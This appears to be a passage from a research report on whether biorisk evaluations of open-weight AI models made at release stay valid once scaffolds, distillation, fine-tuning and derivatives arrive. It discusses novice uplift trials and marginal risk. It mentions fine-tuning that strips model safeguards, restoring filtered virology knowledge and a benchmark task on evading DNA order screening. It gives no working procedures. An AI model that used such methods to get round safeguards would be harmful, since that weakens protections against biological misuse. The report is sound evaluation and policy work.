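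SecureBio's more recent tests used models without biological safeguards, so refusals did not affect the results. On an agent task that involves getting past the screening of DNA orders, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% and the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8%. The newer model did slightly worse here but better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games in both scaffolds, so progress on such games is evidently a poor guide to progress on a particular biology task.

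These tests all run on computers, where an agent can often check its work by running a program. The earlier arithmetic suggests that scaffolds help most in such cases. In a laboratory, an agent's work has to be checked by experiment, which costs money, may take days and can fail for reasons unrelated to the plan. Laboratory robots could narrow this difference. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system by Boiko and colleagues that connected several copies of GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals and a liquid-handling robot. The system planned and carried out chemistry experiments and could detect some failures in its own code. Few people have such equipment, but testing GPT-4 using only written questions would have revealed little about what the whole system could do.

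A developer could learn more about a model's limits by having specialists do the scaffold's job during the test. They would divide a long task into steps, give the model the correct result of each earlier step and tell it when it made a mistake. If the model still failed most of the steps, better planning and memory software would be unlikely to make it succeed. If it completed the steps but failed the whole task, a later scaffold might well enable it to succeed, so the developer should be wary of the low overall score. New tools are harder to account for, because a future program might carry out a step that the model can't do at all.

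## Distillation and successor models

Search tools and scaffolds don't change a model's weights, but many people who download an open-weight model do change them and publish the result under a new name. Some also use one model's answers to train another. A developer who relies on a release-time test needs to know which of these later models the results still apply to.

### How people make new models from old ones

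A fine-tuned derivative is a model made by training released weights further. A merged model combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging the corresponding weights. Merging usually works only when the models share a parent, but it requires no training, so it takes little compute.

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). The student learns to imitate the teacher's answers, often including its reasoning. This doesn't require the teacher's weights, so a customer who can only read a closed model's answers can still distil it.

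A successor is a later model in a developer's range, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which followed Kimi K2. It may start from the earlier model's weights, learn from its outputs, or share only a name with it. These categories overlap, since someone can train released weights on a stronger model's answers and then merge the result with another model.

### When a changed model is still the one the developer tested

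A test result can reasonably be applied to a modified model if the modification could not have moved the score by more than the test's margin of error. Strictly speaking, the result covers only the exact file that the developer tested, but this standard is more practical. People often compress a model to fit a smaller computer, which changes nearly every number in the file but little of what the model can do. Applying the result to every model derived from the tested weights, however, would be too generous.

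In the first case, a hobbyist trains gpt-oss-120b to write shorter, friendlier replies. This hardly changes the model's knowledge of biology, so a capability score measured without refusals should still apply, but results about refusals may not. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on ordinary, harmless datasets unintentionally weakened a model's safety guardrails.

In the second case, a biology company retrains the same model extensively and publishes the new weights, a possibility METR raised about gpt-oss. The company is trying to improve the abilities that the biology tests measured, so the old score describes only the model before retraining. It isn't a reliable lower bound for the new model, because heavy training on one subject can make a model worse at others.

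In the third case, somebody takes a small open model that did badly on every biology test and trains it on the answers of a much stronger model. The number of parameters stays the same, and the change might look fairly minor in a comparison of the two files. But the new model's abilities now depend heavily on the stronger model, which the original developer's tests did not cover.

Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again after any material change in training data, training methods, tools or form of release. By that rule, the company's model and the distilled model would both need new tests. The rule is harder to apply when different people have made dozens of small changes to a model, none of them material by itself.

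### An experiment on biological sequence models

The closest published experiment to the company's retraining used Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. As a safety measure, its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. They reported the model's poor scores on human viruses as evidence that it had learned little about them.

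*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examined whether that ignorance would last. Its framework, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, how closely its predictions about mutations match laboratory results, and how well its internal activity can be used to predict a virus's severity.

Further training restored some of what was missing. Sequence prediction recovered quickly in some tests but barely improved in others. On the mutation measure, the correlation with laboratory results rose from 0.03 to 0.16 (1 would be perfect agreement), close to the score of a comparison model whose developers had not excluded the viruses. Wei and colleagues also found some of the relevant information in Evo 2's internal activity before further training, so its original scores had understated what it had learned.

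Wei and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their experiment. They tested only Evo 2, had severity data for only one type of virus, and did not examine some other potentially harmful abilities. They also say their findings do not show a real-world threat. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked, describes a correlation of about 0.2 as far too low for reliable misuse.

Evo 2's low score was therefore not an upper bound, but a developer who had concluded from it that the model was not yet dangerous would probably still have been right, because the ability that came back was weak. Filtering has withstood more further training in language models. Casper and colleagues suggest this is because filtering seems to last better when it removes a whole scientific field than when it removes a niche topic.

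### Why distillation weakens a release-time bound most

Evo 2's developers could have run this experiment before release, because the data were already public. But developers often can't test the effects of distillation before release, since the best teacher model may not exist yet.

DeepSeek provided some of the clearest evidence of what a new teacher model can do. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, together with smaller models it had made by distilling R1 into open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives scores on a 30-problem mathematics competition and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

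| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, trained by reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Llama 8B, distilled from R1 | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| R1 itself | 79.8% | 71.5% |

DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen 32B by reinforcement learning and another on R1's answers. The distilled copy scored 26 points higher in mathematics and 7 points higher in science. A developer who had tried only reinforcement learning would have underestimated how capable the model could become. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning in its worst-case test of gpt-oss, but the difference might be smaller for that model because it could already reason at length before the test.

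Alibaba published the Qwen2.5 weights in September 2024, four months before R1 came out, so it could not have used R1 as the teacher in a test at release. Every strong model released later may raise M(B, t), the best score an actor can reach by time t, by enlarging the set of available additions.

Other additions are easier to simulate before release. A tester can simulate a better search engine by giving the model the right documents, or a better scaffold by having specialists plan the task and point out mistakes. The nearest substitute for a future teacher would be a large collection of expert answers, which would be expensive and might still be worse than the teacher's. A developer with a stronger unreleased model could use it as the teacher. This test would be useful, but it would cover progress only until other companies' models surpassed the developer's.

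The 1.5-billion-parameter student did far worse than the larger ones, so a very small model probably can't learn all of a strong teacher's knowledge. Distillation's gain over reinforcement learning was also smaller in science than in mathematics, and neither test measures laboratory troubleshooting. A closed teacher may also refuse hazardous biology questions, which would limit what the student learns from it. Distillation could still improve a student's general scientific reasoning, and the student could combine that reasoning with documents from a search tool.

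### The accusations against Chinese companies

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on a large scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and used intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and hide their identities. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to its unauthorised use.

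Chinese officials have rejected this account. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied similar accusations earlier in 2026, saying in a statement quoted by TechRadar that Beijing takes the protection of intellectual property seriously. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite*, 2026). Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways.

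People disagree more about how much distillation explains China's progress. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the companies' model development. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason" for the models' rapid progress in remarks quoted by Just Security.

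The agencies' evidence doesn't settle this, because they describe only how much text the companies collected and from which models. Measuring the effect would require training a similar model without that text. Some of the dates are also puzzling. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 weren't public until after mid-2025, and the original R1 came out in January of that year. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of R1 and V3.

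The skills that the agencies list for DeepSeek and Moonshot include mathematics, software engineering, writing, legal work and tool use, but none is specific to biology. The accusations are therefore better evidence that open models gain general ability from closed ones than that they gain dangerous knowledge of biology.

The size of distillation's effect matters for a release-time bound because it determines how closely open models will follow the closed frontier. In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as companies got better at detecting distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Better detection could slow the next generation of models, but it would not affect weights people have already downloaded.

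The accusations also complicate OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss added little risk, partly because Kimi K2 and other open models performed about as well on some tests. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model. If so, GPT-4o helped raise the baseline that made gpt-oss look less risky.

### Derivatives on model-hosting sites

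Most published derivatives are on Hugging Face, which hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). Many of these models have nothing to do with language or biology. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million of the site's models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded derivatives over several generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads were of models that people had derived at least twice.

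Some of these derivatives are relevant to misuse. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. To check every derivative of a popular model, a tester would have to find them all and then test a large number of models.

Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's parent but doesn't require or verify this. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier survey in which more than 60% of models had no stated parent, though some of those presumably had none to state. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's description was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives had descriptions containing words such as "automatically generated". Somebody who downloads a grandchild of a tested model may find no mention of the original test.

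Researchers can often identify the undisclosed parent of a fine-tuned model from its weights, because ordinary fine-tuning changes them only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares samples of a model's weights with those of 37 well-known base models. In a benchmark of 15 models, it found the right parent for all 13 derivatives and made no false matches in 107 other comparisons. But the benchmark was small, and the publishers of its models had openly documented each model's origin. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could alter the weights to defeat the comparison.

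The tool can't identify a distilled model's teacher, because none of the teacher's weights are in the student. Researchers have to compare behaviour instead. *LLM DNA* (2025) grouped models by how they respond and found a close relationship, not recorded on Hugging Face, between Microsoft's Orca 2 and Vicuna. But similar behaviour may come from a shared ancestor or similar training text, so it is weaker evidence than matching weights.

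If safety testers found a weakness in a parent model, they could use a family tree of models to decide which others to check. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that hostile prompts designed for a parent model work better on its derivatives than prompts designed for unrelated models. But Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping all of Hugging Face with existing methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons.

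A developer can forbid certain uses in a model's licence, but licences are a poor substitute for tracing. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found such restrictions on about 12% of the licensed models on Hugging Face. Some of the most popular families, including Qwen and Mistral, mostly use standard open-source licences without them.

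Licence restrictions sometimes disappear when people publish derivatives of a model. Laufer and colleagues examined about 320,000 pairs of parent models and derivatives and found that 15% had different licences. The changes were mostly from restrictive terms to looser ones, sometimes apparently against the parent's conditions. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on its terms, but Gemma derivatives that changed licence most often adopted one with no restrictions on use.

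AI-specific licences are lost even more often when programmers build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that only 0.4% of applications using models with these licences kept a licence of that type. The other 99.6% probably aren't all violations, because an application's own code can have a different licence as long as its developers include the model's terms. Jewitt (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, audited 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application and concluded that users can't assume they have the rights a permissive licence label describes.

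Even a licence restriction that survives is hard to enforce. McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for checking compliance as "severely lacking". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used even though the licence prohibited it. A licence is also unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack.

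### Who should answer for an imported capability

The developer of a small open model could object that a capability distilled from a stronger model should be attributed to that teacher model, not to the small model's original weights. Even random weights can become a capable model with enough training, so a developer held responsible for everything its model could be trained to do could never release any weights. The teacher's developer may also be better placed to prevent the transfer. The US agencies advise AI companies to watch for suspicious patterns of use and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation.

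This is a good argument about responsibility, but a release-time bound is a prediction. If the developer says nobody will train its model past a danger threshold, and someone later does so by distilling from a new teacher model, the prediction was wrong, whoever is to blame.

The argument works better as a claim about marginal risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger threshold is 60 and an open model scores 30 at release and 65 after distillation. If the best rival open model would have reached 63 with the same teacher, the release added only two points, and somebody could have crossed the threshold without it. If the best rival would have reached 45, the release added 20 points and made the crossing possible. Attributing all the risk to the teacher hides this difference, because the teacher is the same in both cases.

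DeepSeek's results suggest that open models of similar size are often interchangeable as students. Its Qwen 7B and Llama 8B students scored within about five points of each other in mathematics and almost the same in science. But its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored much lower, which shows that the result also depends on the student model. A developer who releases the first large, capable model that others can easily train therefore provides something that the teacher alone did not.

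If the teacher is an open-weight model, an attacker could use it directly, so the student's main advantage is that it costs less to run. Distilling a closed teacher moves some of its ability into a model that nobody monitors, but an attacker can do this only if they have a student model whose weights they can train.

The argument barely applies to the hobbyist's friendlier model. Any dangerous ability in that model was already there when the original developer released it, so the developer should be responsible for it. The one exception is if a stronger model wrote the hobbyist's training examples, because the style adjustment would then also be a small distillation.

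In the case of the biology company, there may be no stronger model to which the new ability can be attributed. The ability comes from the company's data and staff, and from the general reasoning ability that the released weights already had. It seems reasonable to hold the company mainly responsible for publishing the result, whatever its legal duties are, but a developer that invited customisation shares some of the responsibility.

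The argument was made for small distilled models, and for them it justifies attributing much of the added risk to the teacher. The exact share is hard to determine. Casper and colleagues note that researchers lack good methods for measuring how much each of several parents contributed to a model. Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate the proportions in a merge of two models' weights, but a parent that supplied a tenth of the weights might have supplied most of the knowledge of biology.

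More than one teacher model may also be responsible for a student's capabilities. If the US agencies are right about DeepSeek, some of the capabilities that R1 passed to its Qwen and Llama students came from American closed models. Open-weight models can be teachers too. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. A developer that wants imported capabilities counted against the teacher would have to accept the same rule when its own model is the teacher. OpenAI's worst-case test measured only what people could do with the gpt-oss weights themselves.

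## From higher test scores to added misuse risk

Search tools, agent software, further training and distillation can all raise a model's score after release. A higher score adds to the risk of misuse only if the model helps someone do more than they could with help available elsewhere. A developer could therefore be wrong about how far a score will rise and still be right that the release adds little risk.

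### Scores, uplift and marginal risk

An evaluator can get a test score from the model alone, but measuring uplift requires testing people with and without the model. Marginal risk, the risk a release adds, is even harder to measure because it depends on what would happen without the release.

Suppose connecting a search tool to an open model raises its score on laboratory troubleshooting questions from 50 to 70. A novice who was failing because of bad advice might now succeed, but one with clumsy technique may do no better. If the search tool works equally well with a rival open model, the novice who now succeeds could have used the rival instead, and withholding the original model would have made no difference.

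Marginal risk rises when a gain in capability removes an obstacle that was stopping someone and no other available model offers the same gain. For example, an open model might respond unusually well to further training, or be the first that can do a particular task. As people get better at using a model, uplift can also rise while the test score stays the same.

Uplift trials usually compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet, while developers assessing marginal risk compare their model with other models. A model can therefore give large uplift but add almost no marginal risk if a similar model is already available. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

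### Controlled trials of novices

Three groups published controlled trials of novices in 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used computer-based questions and design problems. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had novices write plans for fictitious attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In all three trials, the comparison group had the internet but no language model.

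| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based trial | Planning trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 | 527, about a quarter of them in biology |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | One or two days |
| Models | Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models of mid-2025 | Mainly o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 | One unnamed model before its release |
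| Main biology result | No significant difference in completing the core tasks | Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% | No "material" uplift |

Hong and colleagues ran their trial for Active Site, a research organisation, between June and August 2025. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory on harmless tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use. The companies had switched off the filters that block dangerous biology requests.

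Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), which is compatible with the models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

The other results were more favourable to the models. On cell culture, the most commonly completed of the core tasks, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger among those with models.

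Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the statistical model's assumptions.) The upper end of that interval is the closest these trials come to an upper bound on uplift. But Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. It also estimates an average effect, so it doesn't limit what an unusually able user could do.

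The computer-based trial found a much clearer effect. *LLM Novice Uplift* reports that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The interval is for an odds ratio, which slightly overstates the difference in accuracy. Multiplying the odds of a 5% success rate by 4.16 gives a rate of about 18%, so accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high.

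On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three tests that had an expert baseline. But uplift depends on what the comparison group already has, because a model that helps mainly by finding the right source adds little for someone who has that source. In one exception to the pattern, both groups received the most important scientific paper for a long virology problem, and the people without models did about as well (58%) as the people with them (53%).

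Only ten of the 57 novices answered the written questions, alternating between the two conditions over two months. The effect was large enough that it is probably real, but the sample was small. Some participants in the trial also had experience testing or prompting language models, so an ordinary novice might get less from the same models.

In the planning trial, specialists rated each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon or the firm Nemesys Insights, set a demanding standard for material uplift. On at least one measure, the improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and at least 10% of the scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan with the model and when they used it to revise a plan they had written without it. The improvement met this standard for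 radiological weapons but not for biological weapons, though the model may still have helped with biology by a smaller amount.

A score for the model alone would have been misleading here too. Specialists rated 19% of the biology material as equal to expert teaching, above the researchers' 10% warning level, yet biology showed the least uplift of the four fields.

### Why laboratory uplift was smaller

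*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, compares the laboratory and computer-based results and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This is probably right, but the possible reasons for it have different implications for what later additions could do.

One reason is that laboratory work requires skills that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes practical skill as one of the main barriers that keep novices from making biological weapons. If a lack of practical skill held participants back, a better search tool or a model with a higher test score wouldn't have helped them much.

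Another obstacle is that the models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong in the cloning task, and people with models asked for the correct materials about as often as people without them. Newer software might remove this obstacle. Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology agents that appeared after their trial and make far fewer errors in sequence analysis. In this case, a tool that raised a model's test score could also raise uplift.

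The participants may also have used the models poorly. In the computer-based trial, the best models alone scored 49.2% on a molecular biology test, but novices with access to models scored only 25.3%. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the problem. Heavier use didn't predict success at cell culture, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped. Agent software that requested the right pictures and checked each step might have helped participants more, even with the same model.

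Finally, the laboratory trial was too small to reliably detect a benefit from the models, because fewer participants succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues designed it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The low completion rates are good evidence that the work is hard for novices, but weaker evidence that the models made no difference.

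Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk or the effect of extra tools and scaffolds. The warning is reasonable because they studied typical novices using ordinary chat products.

### How old the tested models are

The laboratory trial began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. By December 2026, the newest of these models was more than 15 months old. The computer-based trial used similar models. One of the most recent, Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025. Gupta and colleagues don't identify their model, so outsiders can't compare it with current ones.

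Specialists have found more to worry about in newer closed models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, although the work still needed human input. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for new kinds of weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

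These are specialists' judgements, and they concern experts and well-resourced groups more than novices. They don't show that a repeat of the laboratory trial would now find a large effect. But the absence of a clear effect in 2025 is weak evidence about much more capable models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Most current estimates put open models three to six months behind closed ones, so these findings about new closed models matter more for open-weight releases than they would if the gap were many years.

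| Measure | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI's index of general ability, average gap | September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Length of tasks that models can complete | September 2026 | 4.4 months |

The December figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. The gap depends on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day. Companies may also have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap larger.

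The September figures are from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which calculated the 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Zhang, writing in June, cites an older Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year. The two estimates use different tests and methods, so the difference between them doesn't by itself show how fast the gap has closed.

None of these is a measure of biology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives more direct evidence. Beam is an open-weight model from the company Reflection, which compared it with 12 other open models on several biology tests. One was SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical knowledge of work with dangerous pathogens. All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%. The closed models in the 2025 computer-based trial had averaged 41.1% on an earlier version of the test's questions.

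So people can now download models that probably contain more knowledge of this subject than the models in the 2025 trials. A developer that publishes weights today can cite those trials as evidence that practical obstacles are real, but not as a test of its own model.

### Skill, materials and intent

Sceptics argue first that a would-be attacker needs more than advice. The attacker must also want to cause mass harm, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work and avoid getting caught. A language model might answer a troubleshooting question very well without changing any of these.

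In one respect, the laboratory trial supports this argument more strongly than its results suggest. Participants had a working laboratory and were supplied with materials that a real attacker would have to obtain alone. But they weren't allowed to ask other people for help or study between sessions, and a real attacker could do both.

How much these obstacles reduce the risk depends on how they combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of making a sound plan, a 2% chance of doing the laboratory work and a 10% chance of getting the materials. If these chances are independent, the attacker succeeds 0.1% of the time. If a later addition to the model raised the chance of a sound plan to 100%, the attacker would succeed 0.2% of the time. The practical obstacles keep the total low, but the addition still doubles it. The addition would make no difference only if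 one of the other steps were impossible.

Similarly, if fewer people intend to attack, there will be fewer attempts, whatever each attempt's chance of success. A more capable model doesn't make people want to attack, but it might make an attack look feasible to someone who would otherwise have given up. None of the trials measured this effect.

Uplift and risk needn't grow at the same rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only a prediction, but it is plausible that practical obstacles weaken the effect of better advice without removing it.

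The obstacles may also matter less to experts. A trained biologist has laboratory skills, may have access to equipment, and could be held back by a specialist problem that a model can solve. All three trials studied novices, so they don't show whether a model that helps a student only a little could help an expert much more.

### Rival models and replacement

Another sceptical argument concerns marginal risk. A new search tool or agent scaffold that makes one open model more useful usually helps other open models too, so a model's score may rise a lot while its advantage over the others stays the same. OpenAI relied on a similar comparison when it argued that gpt-oss added little to what other open models could do.

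As better open models come out, attackers also have less reason to improve older ones, so a developer could argue that it hardly matters how capable its old model could become.

Both points are good reasons not to treat every later gain as a harm caused by the original release. However, additions can help some models more than others, and a general improvement doesn't always carry over to biology. On the text-only part of the VCT, Kimi K3 scored 50.5%, the same as the older Kimi K2.6, so the newer model might not have been any better for someone who wanted help with virology troubleshooting.

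An old model could remain the better choice for misuse if, for instance, its successor's developers had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. The successor might then be more capable in general but less useful to an attacker. The argument from replacement works only if the new model is also better at the dangerous task and just as easy to obtain and run.

### Comparing two open models directly

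Reflection used a human trial to estimate Beam's marginal risk. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans, and nobody tried them in a laboratory.

The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1. Reflection acknowledges that the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

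Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish this, because it had no group with only the internet. The many scores of zero suggest that five hours with either model was seldom enough, and the comparison gives no sign that Beam is riskier than Kimi K3. But the one high score matters more than the averages suggest, because misuse depends on whether anyone succeeds. With ten people in each group, the trial could easily miss a kind of user who does well with Beam.

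A trial with three groups could measure both uplift and marginal risk. One group would have the internet alone, another the best existing open model, and the third the model under review. The trial would also show when a model adds little only because existing open models already give substantial uplift.

### How small increases add up

Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which under its framework means no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. This standard can miss how capable those models already are. On the pathogen test, Beam scored highest of the 13 models, but only 0.3 percentage points above GLM-5.2. All 13 scored at least 17 points above SecureBio's reference score for human experts, which was 31%.

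The same thing can happen with a danger threshold. In an invented example, the threshold is 60 and the best open model scores 42. Five developers then release models in turn. Each considers its release acceptable if its model scores no more than 5 points above the best open model already available.

| Release | Best open score before | New model's score | Added by this release | Added since the start |
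|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 46 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 46 | 50 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 50 | 54 | 4 | 12 |
| D | 54 | 58 | 4 | 16 |
| E | 58 | 62 | 4 | 20 |

Every release passes the developers' test, but the last one crosses the threshold. The developer of E can truthfully say that its model adds no more than each of the others did. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so the test never becomes harder to pass.

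Later additions can make the crossing happen sooner. Suppose that after release C somebody publishes a search tool that adds 7 points to every model. C now scores 61, so the best open system has crossed the threshold without anyone releasing a new model. D is still only 4 points better than C because the tool raises both scores equally, so a developer who looked only at marginal risk would find no reason to stop.

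One solution is to measure every release against a fixed baseline. If the limit were 10 points above the original 42, A and B would pass but C would not. OpenAI's capability threshold similarly compares models with the tools available in 2021.

If another developer ignores the rule and releases C anyway, a fixed baseline still forbids releasing a similar model, even though withholding it no longer prevents much harm. The sceptics are right that refusing such a release may deprive researchers of a useful model and add little safety. Both comparisons are therefore useful, because the marginal one estimates what a single developer's decision would change, and the fixed one shows whether the whole series of releases is becoming dangerous.

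The marginal comparison can understate or overstate the effect of one developer's decision. If the developer of E expects its release to lead others to publish models of similar strength, the effect is larger than 4 points. If another developer was going to publish such a model next month anyway, the effect is smaller and lasts only a month. Estimating the effect therefore requires predictions about other companies, which biology tests cannot provide.

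### Models that are good enough and easy to run

Many comparisons of open models cover only the strongest one. An attacker may care more about whether a model is good enough for the task and whether they can run it privately.

Tse and colleagues argue that running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and technical skill. The added risk from these models therefore comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. This usefully corrects the idea that anyone who can download a frontier model can use it fully.

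But smaller models are close behind. Mozilla reports that in September 2026 the best model that could run on one server scored 10 points below the top model on a general index, and the best that could run on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single graphics processor, was more than a year old when Reflection included it in a comparison of 13 models, and it scored well above the human experts' reference score on the pathogen test.

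That result shows that a model can fall far behind the frontier and still score well on a test that matters for misuse, though it doesn't show that gpt-oss would help a novice in a laboratory. If a later scaffold made such a model easier for novices to use, people could run the two together on fairly modest hardware, and the combination would still matter even if a better model were available on a large server.

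### Why trials can't keep up with releases

Uplift trials can reveal obstacles that question sets miss, but they take a long time. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a researcher who helped run it (METR, 2026). Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a release.

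The researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for the models released in between. Even if a trial found a problem in a closed model late, the company could still tighten its safeguards. The proposal excludes releases that nobody can undo. For an open-weight model, the result would have to come before the release, and even then it would apply only to the tools and users in the trial. METR also warns that people may be slow to learn how to use a new model, and that others can take months to build software that makes it more useful.

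## Testing again after release

A test run before release can't cover software that other people have yet to write. Reassessment means testing the released model or its derivatives again, with the additions available by then. If reassessment of a closed model gives a bad result, the company can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. With open weights, it is less clear who would do the testing and what anyone could do about a bad result.

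### Four choices

Anyone designing a reassessment scheme has to decide what triggers a test, what to test, who runs it, who pays for it, and what happens after a bad result.

The simplest trigger for retesting is a date, such as the first anniversary of the release. Everyone can plan for it, but a model's abilities don't change on a schedule. A new search tool or training method is a better reason to test, if somebody is watching for them and can tell which ones matter. A derivative might also justify a test if many people download it, or if its maker trained it on biology. Incidents are useful triggers in cybersecurity, where small attacks are common, but in biology they may come too late because the first serious incident could be an outbreak.

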